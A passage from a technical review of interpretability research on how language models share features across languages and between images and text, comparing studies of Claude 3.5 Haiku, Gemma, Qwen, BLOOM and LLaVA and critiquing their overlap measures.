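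The crossover at about four times was fairly consistent across the three languages, and this consistency is more informative than the strength itself. In another experiment in the paper, the researchers replaced Texas with other places in a question about a state capital. The replacements that needed more strength were not US states, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit. By the same reasoning, if the French and Chinese circuits were different from the English one, features from an English prompt should have needed more strength in those languages, but they did not.

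During a swap, Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their new values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer agree with the graph by construction and don't test it independently. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, which prevented them from adjusting the groups to fit the results.

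Many features seem to be active simply on the word "hot" or "small". For the "hot" swap, the researchers chose those with the most influence on the answer. These features were sufficient for the swap, but other features for the same words may be less widely shared.

### English as the default output

Wendler et al. and Schut et al. had found that the middle layers of other models lean towards English. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey et al. found that the middle-layer features are multilingual, but that their links to output words favour English. The features for "large" often directly promote "large" or "big" more strongly than the equivalents in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on an extra step, in which other features promote a particular word in a particular language.

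The English quotation mark has only a weak and mixed direct effect on the features that promote "large" in English. It acts mainly by suppressing other features that make the English word less likely. One of these promotes the word for "large" in Romance languages such as French and inhibits it in other languages, especially English. In the researchers' words, English is the "default output" of a multilingual representation.

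These links fit the suggestion that English words appear under the logit lens partly because of the output vectors. When the prompt is in French, the lens would pick up the direct push towards "large" or "big" but miss the later features that produce "grand". But the evidence from Wendler and colleagues comes from Llama-2, which may not have the same links.

### Measuring overlap in translated paragraphs

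One antonym says little about how much models share in general. Lindsey and colleagues report that three simple prompts used the same important nodes in every language, even though the versions had no tokens in common. To go beyond selected examples, they took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each text. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they then computed the intersection over union:

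$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|F_A \cap F_B|}{|F_A \cup F_B|} = \frac{|F_A \cap F_B|}{|F_A| + |F_B| - |F_A \cap F_B|}$$

where $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the sets of features active on the two texts in that layer. The baseline is the same calculation for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Suppose an English paragraph activates 400 features in some layer and its French translation activates 420, with 205 in common. The union has 400 + 420 − 205 = 615 features, so the IoU is 205/615, or 0.33. An unrelated French paragraph that also activates 420 features might share only 82 with the English one, which makes the union 738 and the IoU 0.11. The translation shares 123 more features with the original than the unrelated paragraph does, and their common content can explain this difference.

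In this example, an IoU of 0.33 means that about half of each text's features are also active on the other. Even if the French text activated every English feature, 20 French features would be left over, so the highest possible IoU is 400/420, or 0.95.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, overlap was low in the first and last layers, which have to handle the tokens of a particular language, and higher in the middle. Because the measure covers many topics, it is better evidence of widespread sharing than the antonym circuit. It does not test whether the shared features do the same job in each language. The swaps did test this, but only for a few groups of features.

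### What "more than twice" compares

The researchers repeated the measurement on a smaller model. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the higher overlap, and the difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs that don't share an alphabet. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion of its features between languages" compared with the smaller model, and concludes that shared circuitry increases with scale.

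"Twice the proportion" could mean several things. Suppose that in the smaller model the two paragraphs also activate 400 and 420 features but share only 116. If unrelated paragraphs again have an IoU of 0.11, the same data give three different ratios:

| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the English text's features | 29% | 51% | 1.8 |
| IoU | 0.16 | 0.33 | 2.0 |
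| IoU above the baseline | 0.05 | 0.22 | 4.1 |

In this sentence, Anthropic doesn't specify which of these it compares, or in which layers and languages. It also moves from features to circuitry, and the antonym example shows how the two differ. Twenty features were active on all three prompts, but only half had enough influence to appear in every graph. A model could double its shared features without doubling the computation that relies on them.

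Two models are also too few to establish a trend. The smaller one has no published description, so its size, training data and length of training are unknown, and any of these could affect the overlap. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have seen more Chinese text, which would help explain why the largest gains involved Chinese. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) shows that training data alone can change overlap. In models trained for that study, overlap rose with the share of English in the data.

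The uneven improvement is some evidence against a purely technical explanation. If the larger model's dictionary just had more features that are active on almost any text, overlap should have risen by similar amounts for all pairs, including unrelated paragraphs. However, the smaller model's dictionary would also produce this pattern if it represented Chinese poorly.

### Dictionary quality and thresholds

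Comparing two models by their features means comparing two dictionaries as well. Qian and Scherrer measure how faithfully a dictionary reproduces a hidden state as

$$1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction of $h$. They treat this as a limit on what an analysis of features can establish. Missing features can make overlap either too low or too high, so a fair comparison of model sizes would report the reconstruction error for each language in both models.

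An experiment on five small open models shows how much the choice of dictionary can affect the measured overlap between languages. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two dictionaries on the same hidden states, taken from solutions to school mathematics problems in six languages. One was an ordinary SAE. The other was also rewarded for giving similar features to all solutions of the same problem. In Phi-3-mini, the share of active features common to two languages was 1–17% with the ordinary dictionary and 9–39% with the other, depending on the layer. This is an extreme example because the second dictionary was trained directly to increase overlap, and there is no sign that Anthropic did anything similar.

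The second kind of dictionary did not always find features that were more interchangeable between languages. Bogdanov and Huang exchanged the values of shared features between two languages and measured how much the model's next-token prediction changed. With the second kind of dictionary, the prediction changed less per shared feature in all 25 layers tested in two Qwen models, in seven of 17 in Llama-3.2-3B, and in none of 16 in Gemma-3-4B. Overlap had also increased in Gemma's representations, so greater overlap does not guarantee more interchangeable features.

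The rule for counting a feature as active matters too. Lindsey and colleagues counted features that were active anywhere in a paragraph, so one weak activation on one token was enough. A simplified calculation shows the consequence. If every feature has the same probability $p$ of being active on a token, independently of everything else, the probability that it is active somewhere in $n$ tokens is

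$$q = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

and the IoU of two unrelated texts is roughly $q/(2-q)$. With $p = 0.001$, this gives 0.05 for texts of 100 tokens and 0.46 for texts of 1,000 tokens, although the texts have nothing in common. Doubling $p$ to 0.002, as a more lenient threshold might do, raises the value for 100 tokens to 0.10. So a difference in thresholds between two dictionaries could by itself double the raw overlap. The unrelated baseline would rise as well, which is why it matters whether "more than twice" refers to overlap above the baseline.

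Real features vary much more than this, but Karne had a similar problem with Gemma 3. When the comparison included features active anywhere in a sentence, IoU was close to 1 and related texts no longer stood out clearly from unrelated ones. Karne therefore used only the last token. Lindsey and colleagues' results differed between layers and models, so their measure cannot have been saturated to the same degree.

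In Karne's final measurements of layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, the typical active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% of active features were within 10% of their thresholds. Comparable figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku and the smaller model would show whether borderline activations could account for part of the difference between the two models.

### Longer texts and higher overlap

In a September 2025 post in *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic reported that IoU between translations rises with the length of the text. The researchers considered two explanations. Longer texts may activate more features by accident, or more features unrelated to meaning, such as those for position in the text. Alternatively, the model may represent a text's meaning better as it processes more of the text, which would make its representations of the two translations more alike.

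To separate these explanations, they took paired English and French paragraphs and compared the first sentences with each other, then the last sentences. Last sentences are on average no longer than first sentences, so if length alone raised the overlap, the two comparisons should give similar results. But the last sentences usually had the higher IoU, as expected if the model uses the preceding text to build a fuller representation.

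When the researchers repeated the test with sentences from unrelated paragraphs, the result was reversed, with first sentences overlapping more than last sentences. This makes position features an unlikely explanation, since a feature that is active late in any text would also raise the overlap between unrelated last sentences. It seems more likely that features become more specific to the subject as a paragraph goes on, which would increase the overlap between translations and reduce it between unrelated texts. Openings may also resemble one another whatever their subject, but that would explain only the result for unrelated sentences.

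The test rules out accidental activations and position features as the whole explanation. They could still cause some of the rise with length, because the test compares sentences of similar length and so removes the accumulation that could inflate the score for a whole paragraph. The test also covers only English and French, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

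The test also does not address the comparison between models, because the post only compares positions in a text. It does suggest that a larger model's representations of two translations might converge sooner, since the model may make better use of earlier sentences. Measuring IoU sentence by sentence in both models would show whether the larger model starts with more overlap or gains it faster.

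### Tests of the size trend in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison. Anthropic has released tools for generating attribution graphs of open models and used them to study multilingual representations in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Testing the effect of size, however, requires several models from one family, preferably with similar training and comparable dictionaries.

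Karne provides such a comparison for Gemma 3, with models of 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Karne presents the similar overlap of whole feature sets as a check that the result holds across sizes, not as a trend. The test of individual features is more informative. The table shows how often features shared by English and Russian were inactive on other versions of a sentence. The labels come from the same labelling model at all three sizes, and the Serbian values are averages over the two scripts:

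| Depth | Version of the sentence | 1B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About halfway | English paraphrase | 15.2% | 11.7% | 9.5% |
| About halfway | Serbian | 35.6% | 20.4% | 21.8% |
| Late layers | English paraphrase | 5.9% | 10.0% | 7.9% |
| Late layers | Serbian | 53.8% | 32.6% | 26.3% |

Features carried over to Serbian much better in the 12B model than in the 1B model. From 12B to 27B, transfer did not improve halfway through the model and improved less in the late layers. The 1B model may be too small to represent Serbian well, in which case sharing would rise steeply with model size at first and then level off. Anthropic's result would fit the same curve if its smaller model was very small. However, the dictionaries were the same size for all three models, so they may not describe each model equally well.

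*Qwen-Scope* reports modestly more feature overlap across languages in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B. For each of 13 languages, the researchers looked for features that activated more often on toxic messages than on harmless ones, then compared the ten best features across languages. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and between related European languages, and it was "somewhat stronger and more stable" in the larger model. Features found in English also detected toxic messages in other languages better in the 8B model, though detection was worse in both models for Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic.

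The 8B model's dictionary was twice as large as the other model's, which might be expected to lower its overlap, since overlap in Karne's tests fell when the dictionary grew. But overlap between lists of the ten best features also depends on how clearly those features stand out from the rest. If toxicity features are more distinct in the larger model, chance affects the selection less, and the lists will match better even if languages share features in the same way.

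Other results give little support for a general effect of size. In Bogdanov and Huang's experiment, each model solved the problems separately in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and the analysis included only problems that it had solved correctly in all six. With ordinary dictionaries, two languages had these shares of their 128 active features in common:

| Model | Parameters | Features shared, by layer |
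|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7 and 4 billion | 11–15%, rising to 50–62% |
| Gemma-3 | 4 billion | 87–96% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 4–6% |

The two Qwen models followed nearly the same pattern, although one has more than twice as many parameters. Models of similar size from different families differed widely. Bogdanov and Huang suggest that architecture matters more than scale, but the families also differ in training data, and only 60 problems qualified for Llama, compared with 202 for the larger Qwen model. The shares also include features that are active on almost any mathematical solution, so Gemma's 90% cannot be compared directly with an IoU above an unrelated baseline.

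The depths also differ from those in the paragraph experiment. In every model except Phi, similarity between languages peaked in the last eighth of the layers rather than in the middle. The measurement used the final token of the written solution, after which the model had to give an answer in the same structured format in every language, so there was little need for the late layers to prepare different words for different languages.

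### Attention heads and the length of training

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) used no dictionaries and examined attention, which is missing from the antonym graphs. They studied how models match a verb to its subject, as in Spanish "hablo" ("I speak") and "hablas" ("you speak"). They gave a model two prompts that differed only in the subject, then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the first run into the second and measured how much this restored the first verb ending. Repeating this for every head shows which heads matter in each language.

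The maps had an average correlation of 0.59 across 24 languages that change the verb in this way. The heads also tended to attend to similar parts of the prompt. English was closer to these languages when the subject required a verb ending, as in "he speaks". Sharing therefore depends on both the model and whether two languages need the same operation.

Gidi and colleagues then compared 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, including five sizes of BLOOM and three of Qwen2. Similarity increased with size in some families, but levelled off or changed only slightly in others. Better accuracy did not reliably come with greater similarity. Differences in dictionary quality do not affect these results, but the results cover only one piece of grammar. Larger models could still share more of the features for topics and facts, which make up much of what a paragraph activates.

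The length of training had a clearer effect. Gidi and colleagues examined BLOOM-1.7B at eight points between 1,000 and 300,000 training steps and found that similarity generally increased, rising rapidly early on for some pairs of languages and more slowly for others. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that feature overlap also grew as BLOOM-1B trained. The overlap was higher between languages with the same script, and lower for Arabic and Hindi, which had less training text. If Anthropic's smaller model was trained on less text than Claude 3.5 Haiku, that alone could explain why it shared fewer features.

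### Accuracy in English and other languages

Anthropic suggests that a shared conceptual space could let Claude learn something in one language and use it in another. If larger models share more features across languages, their answers should depend less on the language of the question. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tested open-weight models on questions that require no regional knowledge, so that gaps in local knowledge would not distort the comparison. It found that larger models were more accurate overall, but found no reliable evidence that the gap between English and other languages narrowed with size.

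*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) compared models' answers to the same question in different languages. Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 32B were more accurate than smaller models in their families, but their answers were hardly more consistent across languages. Even the larger models could not use some knowledge in Yoruba that they could use in other languages.

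These results weaken the practical argument from shared features more than they weaken the measurement of those features. To answer a question, a model also has to retrieve the right fact and express it, and either step can fail in one language even if the question activates the same features in every language. Anthropic's comparison also used English, French and Chinese, which have far more text available than Yoruba. Measuring feature overlap and answer consistency on the same questions, in models of several sizes, would show whether one predicts the other.

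## Small models trained on chosen mixtures of languages

Almost every model in the experiments so far learned from large amounts of English. The other languages may share features because each aligned with English, and so with the rest. Comparing released models cannot settle this because they differ in too many ways besides their mixture of languages, which some developers don't publish. Baichuan-2 leans towards Chinese and BLOOM has no clear latent language, but both learned from plenty of English, and they differ from Llama in their tokenisers and many other ways.

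A researcher who trains models from scratch can change the mixture of languages and keep everything else the same. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues did this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (November 2025, revised 2026).

### Nine models and five languages

The main models have 12 layers and 177.6 million parameters, in the style of GPT-2, and learned from web text. A smaller set, with four layers and 68.5 million parameters, learned from simple children's stories translated into all five languages: English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Harrasse and colleagues trained both sizes on four mixtures with different shares of English, and one more 12-layer model on no English at all. With a budget of 3.55 billion tokens per 12-layer model, the mixtures work out as follows:

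| English | Each other language | Tokens in each other language |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% | 89 million |
| 70% | 7.5% | 266 million |
| 50% | 12.5% | 444 million |
| 20% | 20% | 710 million |
| 0% | 25% | 888 million |

As the last column shows, a larger share of English also means less Arabic, so if Arabic does badly in the 90% model, the cause could be either the dominance of English or the shortage of Arabic.

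All models use the same tokeniser, which has 119,547 tokens and was built from equal amounts of text in the five languages. The researchers also trained cross-layer transcoders with 24,576 features per layer on equal amounts of each language, to avoid the bias of dictionaries trained mostly on English.

### How multilingual each layer is

For each feature, the researchers took the 100 short sequences on which it was most active and calculated the share in each language. The feature's multilingual score is the entropy of these shares, as in SAE-LAPE, but divided by the maximum possible entropy to give a value between 0 and 1. A feature with 20 sequences in each language scores 1, one with 50 in French and 50 in German scores 0.43, and one with all 100 in French scores 0. A layer's score is the average of its features' scores, weighted toward features that are active more often.

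In the 12-layer models, the score is low in the first layers, rises sharply in the middle and falls again towards the output. The paper calls this curve U-shaped, but it is an upside-down U. The pattern is the same for every mixture, and Harrasse and colleagues also found it in Llama-3.2-1B. In the four-layer models, all layers have similar scores. A model may need a certain depth for its layers to specialise this way, although the two sets of models were also trained on different kinds of text.

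The weighting makes the fall near the output harder to interpret. Suppose that a layer has 100 features for concepts, each active on 0.1% of tokens and with a score of 0.9. If the layer also has one feature that is active on half of all French tokens and on nothing else, that feature is active on 10% of tokens in a balanced sample and scores 0. The layer's average is then

$$\frac{100 \times 0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0}{100 \times 0.001 + 0.1} = 0.45$$

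instead of 0.9, even though the concepts are as widely shared as before. Such features do exist in the last layers, so part of the fall may reflect a few very common language features and not a loss of shared ones.

A high score also doesn't prove that a feature stands for the same thing in each language. Many first-layer features respond mainly to one token but also to some unrelated ones, which can belong to other languages. The researchers based the main result on the 100 strongest sequences partly to reduce this effect.

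### The model without English

The model trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese produced the same rise and fall, with its peak in layers 5 and 6 of 12. None of its four languages was dominant, so the result counts against any explanation that requires a dominant language. This model is also a cleaner test than BLOOM, because BLOOM's most common language is English and the logit lens is unreliable in its middle layers.

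Harrasse and colleagues conclude that a shared space is "a fundamental architectural property", which goes further than their evidence. One model trained without English shows that English isn't necessary, but not that the architecture is enough. The four-layer models are also transformers, and they lack the pattern. The training text also probably contained some English, since French and German web pages tend to include English words and names.

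The score gives little information about how the model uses its multilingual features, so the researchers drew attribution graphs for the mixtures that include English, using prompts such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four" in several languages. When the next word was a content word, the middle layers had groups of multilingual features in every mixture. When it was a grammatical word, as after "It was a piece", the groups mostly belonged to one language. Schut and colleagues had found a similar split with the logit lens, where grammatical words mostly did not pass through the English stage.

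Two models can learn similar circuits even when they have no language in common. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-2 small, which was trained on English, with a Chinese model of the same architecture. Both models had to complete sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Both used attention heads that detect the repeated name, heads that suppress it and heads that copy the other name. However, each model had one type of head that the other lacked, and the Chinese model ranked the right name first only 57.5% of the time, compared with 97.5% for GPT-2.

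The multilingual BLOOM-560M used mostly the same heads for the English and Chinese versions of this task. The heads' activation frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between this task and an English past-tense task. But the result for separate models suggests that a multilingual model could build the same circuit twice, once for each language, since training on either language alone can lead to the same method. Similar methods are therefore weaker evidence of sharing than the same heads or features being active in both languages.

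### From "pivot language" to shared representations

The first version of *Tracing Multilingual Representations* called the common space of the middle layers a "pivot language". The revised version mostly speaks of shared multilingual representations, though the older term remains in a few places. In translation, a pivot is an intermediate language, such as English when someone translates Finnish into English and then into Korean. The term therefore suggests that the middle layers work in some particular language, most likely English. But a representation can be shared by several languages without resembling the words of any of them.

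The new term fits the measurements better. A feature that is equally active in all five languages scores 1 whether its direction is closer to the English word, closer to the Chinese word or equally close to both. The multilingual score therefore can't distinguish a neutral space from one that is closer to English, and the researchers acknowledge that models trained mostly on English may still align more closely with it. The experiment does show that models can develop widely shared features without being trained mostly on one language.

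### Features that select the output language

A model has to turn the concepts shared in its middle layers into words of the right language. Harrasse and colleagues attribute much of this to a small set of features in the last layers. Most features in a transcoder are active on only a few tokens, but these are active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in their language. The tokens where they are inactive are mostly at the start of a text, where it is often still unclear whether the text is in English, French or German.

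In the attribution graphs, these late features get most of their input from token embeddings and early-layer features. So information about the language passes through the middle layers in the residual stream, alongside the shared concepts.

To test whether the late features matter, the researchers used the prompt about the seasons in the model with 20% English. They suppressed the features for the prompt's language and activated those for another. The output switched to the second language, and they report that such interventions reliably shift the output language. The late features therefore help determine which language the model answers in, though the researchers describe decoding as relying on them only partly.

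Lindsey and colleagues changed the language of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer by swapping features in the first few layers. The two experiments are compatible if early features detect the language and late features use that information. The small models also had early features for the expected language after an opening quotation mark, as in the "opposite of small" prompt, but these features did not appear consistently in other prompts.

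In both the small models and Llama, dominant languages had fewer of the late-layer features that activate very often than other languages did. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that English is the default output and so needs less promotion from features. Lindsey and colleagues had drawn the same conclusion from the links between Claude's features and its output words.

The paper also reports that, among the late features, the overlap between English features and those of the other languages rose from about 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training mixture rose from 20% to 90%. For this comparison, a feature belongs to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. By this definition, a feature can belong to both English and French only if exactly half of its sequences are in each, which should almost never happen. The percentages can't follow from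 the definition as stated, so they are poor evidence that training on more English makes languages share more features.

### Weak features and broken words

Most models do better in English than in other languages, although shared concepts should help them answer equally well in every language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations* gives three causes: late features that are only weakly active, weak groups of features in the middle layers, and tokenisation that forces the early layers to put words back together.

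The clearest example is the prompt 'The opposite of "men" is "'. In the graphs, one group of features for men and women leads to "women", while another copies "men" from the prompt. In the model trained on 90% English, the first group is missing when the prompt is in Arabic, and the model gives the wrong answer. In the model trained on 50% English, the group is present in Arabic too. So a model can have this type of circuit but lack part of it in one of its languages.

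When the researchers added the missing features and weakened the copying ones, the Arabic answer became correct. They tried strengths from 1 to 30 in each direction and kept the ones that worked best. This test is easy to pass, because a strong enough push towards the concept of women should make the word "women" more likely whatever caused the original mistake.

Tokenisation is a problem even for the model with equal amounts of all five languages. That model fails in Arabic on "Football, cycling, baseball are all", where the answer should be "sports", and strengthening the features for that answer corrects it. The shared tokeniser cuts an Arabic word into 1.97 tokens on average, compared with 1.53 for an English word, and the pieces are less useful:

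| | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| How well tokens match meaningful parts of words (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Tokens with no meaning of their own | 89% | 58% |

The tokenizer splits English "reading" into "read" and "ing", for example, but splits the Arabic for "the radar" into "al-r", "ad" and "ar". The first three or four layers then have to rebuild the word before the model can do much with its meaning. The link from the tokens to the features for the answer was weaker in languages with more fragmented words (correlation −0.82).

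The paper describes this as a tokeniser bias towards English, but its appendix suggests a different cause. The tokeniser divides its vocabulary fairly among the five languages, but it merges characters that often occur next to each other, which seems to suit English word structure better than Arabic. Adding more Arabic text therefore might not solve the problem.

Harrasse and colleagues also compared models before and after fine-tuning on a language to see what further training repairs. Fine-tuning strengthened the weak features and the links between them. The early layers also became better at assembling words with Arabic and German, but worse with Chinese. The researchers suspect that the model was memorising Chinese instead of learning rules for it. All these explanations are based on a few prompts in small models, and the researchers warn that their findings may not hold for other tasks.

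### Right in English, wrong in Italian

*Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) locates the problem elsewhere, in a study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Anna Faris?" In English the model goes from the actress to the United States and then to Washington. In Italian it goes to Canada instead and answers Toronto, though Canada's capital is Ottawa.

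The researchers traced both runs through single neurons and attention heads. Many of the important neurons were the same in both languages, including one for the United States and one for Washington. Seven of the ten most important attention heads were also shared across English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. But a head that attended to the "America" neurons in English attended to the "Canada" neurons in Italian. When the researchers amplified the "America" neurons and suppressed the "Canada" neurons, the model answered "Washington" in Italian.

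This is a better test than adding features for women to the Arabic prompt, because the researchers supplied only the country and the model still had to find its capital. The second reasoning step must therefore work in Italian once the first has succeeded.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is present and the model merely fails to reach it. They tested this by retraining only the attention heads, using 2,000 Japanese examples. These are the percentages of correct answers on new questions:

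| Heads retrained | Japanese | Italian | English | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 20.0 | 23.0 | 15.3 |
| 40 most important | 20.3 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 18.6 |
| 100 least important | 17.1 | 21.5 | 26.7 | 17.6 |

Training on Japanese also improved the answers in Italian, as expected if the languages share the heads. However, retraining the least important heads gave about two thirds of the average gain, so much of the improvement came from practice with this type of question rather than from repairing the faulty heads. English improved too, although the fault was supposed to be in the other languages.

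The two accounts of the gap are partly compatible. Harrasse and colleagues used attribution graphs, which hold attention fixed. They could see that a group of features was weak in Arabic, but not whether an attention head had failed to pass on the information that would activate it. Fragmented words are a less likely explanation for the gap in Italian, which is written in the Latin alphabet. Sun and colleagues chose cases that the model gets right in English, so their results can't show how often it lacks the fact in every language. This may be common, since the model answers only 23% of the questions correctly in English.

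### Facts that stay in the language they came in

A model can have shared concepts and still keep what it knows about them separate. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models on two languages in equal amounts and mixed in facts about invented things, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. They controlled how often each of 2,048 facts appeared in each language, from never to 1,000 times, and then asked multiple-choice questions about it. For questions in language $A$, they fitted

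$$\text{accuracy}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of times the fact appeared in languages $A$ and $B$. The ratio $\beta_B / \beta_A$ gives the value of reading a fact in the other language. At 100%, it helps as much as reading the fact in the language of the question, and at 0% it doesn't help at all.

| Languages | Parameters | Value of a fact from the other language |
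|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | 360 million | −2.6% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | 7 billion | −1.5% |

The small negative values are noise around zero. In the last two rows, both "languages" are English, but each word has different token numbers in each copy. Grammar, culture and text quality are identical, yet the model didn't transfer facts between the copies. It had learned the two copies separately, giving their token embeddings much the same structure without matching each token to its counterpart.

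Facts did carry over when the researchers forced the two copies to share part of each token's embedding. Sharing 20% of the embedding raised the value to 8.6%, and sharing half raised it to 82.7%. For English and Arabic, they instead rewarded the model for giving parallel passages similar activations. The value rose only to 2.5%, so similar activations don't by themselves make a fact available in both languages.

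Two differences between the studies may explain why this result seems to conflict with the shared features in the small models of Harrasse and colleagues. Real languages have more in common than two copies of English with separate tokens, because digits, punctuation and many names look the same in each. Such tokens could give a model a starting point for matching the rest. The two studies also measure different things. A model may use the same feature for "company" in English and Arabic but store the link between Cultramive and bicycles in a form that only English text activates. Neither study measured both shared features and the transfer of facts in the same model.

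Gaber and colleagues trained their models on roughly the amount of text that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget, which is far less than most released models are trained on. Facts might carry over better between languages after longer training. They would also carry over better if the training text stated them in several languages, as it does for most well-known facts.

### When sharing appears during training

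BLOOM's developers published snapshots of the models from different points in training, so researchers can see when languages begin to share features. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) looked for neurons that respond to 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy". For each concept and language, they ranked the neurons by how well their activity separates sentences with the concept from sentences without it, and kept the top 500.

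Early in training, the lists for different languages had little in common. By the end, two languages shared about a sixth of each list on average, whereas random lists would share less than 1%. In BLOOM-560M, which has 24 layers, the overlap grew mainly in layers 10 to 17. The first layers also had many neurons for concepts, but these mostly differed between languages, probably because these layers respond to particular words.

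The researchers then switched on the 500 neurons they had found using Spanish sentences about a concept and let the model generate text without a prompt. After 10,000 training steps, the model mostly wrote about the concept in Spanish. After 400,000 steps, it still wrote about the concept, but usually in English. Neurons found using Swahili sentences never led to Swahili text.

English is also the most common language in BLOOM's training data, so the model is most likely to write in English when it has no prompt. The change therefore shows that the neurons stopped pushing the model towards Spanish while still pushing it towards earthquakes, not that they came to represent English words.

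Holmström and colleagues tracked BLOOM and SmolLM3, a newer model with 3 billion parameters, and describe the rise in sharing as abrupt. In the 1.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, their nearest-neighbour measure of sharing jumped between steps 10,000 and 100,000, but a steady rise over that long interval would look the same. SmolLM3 already showed strong sharing at its first published snapshot, after 40,000 steps. Gidi and colleagues, using attention heads, found a mostly gradual increase in a slightly larger BLOOM.

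Holmström and colleagues' measures showed that BLOOM-560M never developed much sharing during its initial training, although Riemenschneider and Frank saw concept neurons converge in the same model. These findings can both be right, because the nearest-neighbour measure uses the whole hidden state, and a few hundred shared neurons may not be enough to move a token closer to tokens from other languages. Later training on instructions raised the model's score from 0.25 to 0.37, close to the 0.40 of the largest BLOOM model that Holmström and colleagues tested.

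Riemenschneider and Frank attribute the convergence to compression. When a model no longer has room to store everything separately, it saves space by using one representation for several languages. If limited room were the main cause, smaller models should share more. But the smallest BLOOM shares less than the larger ones, and facts carried over slightly better between English and Arabic in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the one with 360 million. Size alone isn't a good predictor either. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on far more text than BLOOM-560M, shows strong sharing at about the same size.

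## Image and text features inside vision-language models

BLOOM and the other multilingual models learned all their languages at once, but developers usually build a vision-language model by connecting an image encoder to a finished language model. If pictures activate features that the language model learned from text, the two kinds of input can share features without being learned together.

### From a photo to the residual stream

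Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, describe how LLaVA and many other vision-language models make this connection. The image encoder computes a vector $v_i$ for each patch of the picture, and a small network called the projector converts it into a vector of the same length as the language model's hidden states. These image tokens then join the embeddings $e_j$ of the text tokens in a single sequence:

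$$x = [p_1, \ldots, p_m, e_1, \ldots, e_n], \qquad p_i = \text{proj}(v_i)$$

From this point on, the same attention heads and MLPs process both. Training uses pictures with captions and minimises

$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, \text{image})$$

where the $y_t$ are the tokens of the caption. In some models only the projector learns from this, while in others, including LLaVA, the language model changes as well.

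Text and images can share features because they pass through the same layers. An MLP that responds to the direction for "dog" will respond to any hidden state with a large component in that direction, whether it comes from a word or an image patch. If the projector maps dog patches to that direction, the model can apply its existing computations about dogs to them.

But the training objective doesn't require this. It scores only the words of the caption, so the image patches can have any representation that later text positions can use through attention. The model isn't trained to predict a next word at the image tokens, so there is no direct pressure for their hidden states to resemble words, even in the last layers. If the language model is also trained, it can develop separate directions for images.

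### Features for text and images in LLaVA-NeXT

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on photos, although the SAE that found it was trained only on text. An SAE trained this way can reveal shared features, but it can't contain features that only images use, so it can't show what fraction of all features are shared. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) therefore trained SAEs on a mixture of image and text tokens from 1.2 million captioned images. They studied LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which combines the language model Vicuna with CLIP's image encoder, and trained one SAE with about 32,000 features at each of layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of 32. On average, five features were active on each token.

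People then sorted a random sample of 25 features per layer. For each feature, a rater looked at text and pictures that activated it to different degrees and described the text and the pictures separately. The feature counted as multimodal only if the two descriptions matched, as they would for a feature active on pictures of boots and on the word "boots".

The share of multimodal features rose with depth. Rajaram and colleagues describe text and image representations as "quite disjoint" overall but increasingly shared in deeper layers. However, if 40% of a sample of 25 features is multimodal, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way, so the general rise is more credible than any difference between neighbouring layers.

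The SAEs also reconstructed the hidden states of image tokens better than those of text tokens. When the researchers replaced only the image tokens' hidden states with the SAEs' reconstructions, accuracy on three sets of questions about pictures fell only slightly. When they replaced the hidden states at every position, accuracy fell almost to chance. They suspect that the text in the questions differed too much from the captions used to train the SAEs.

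### Steering with pictures and with words

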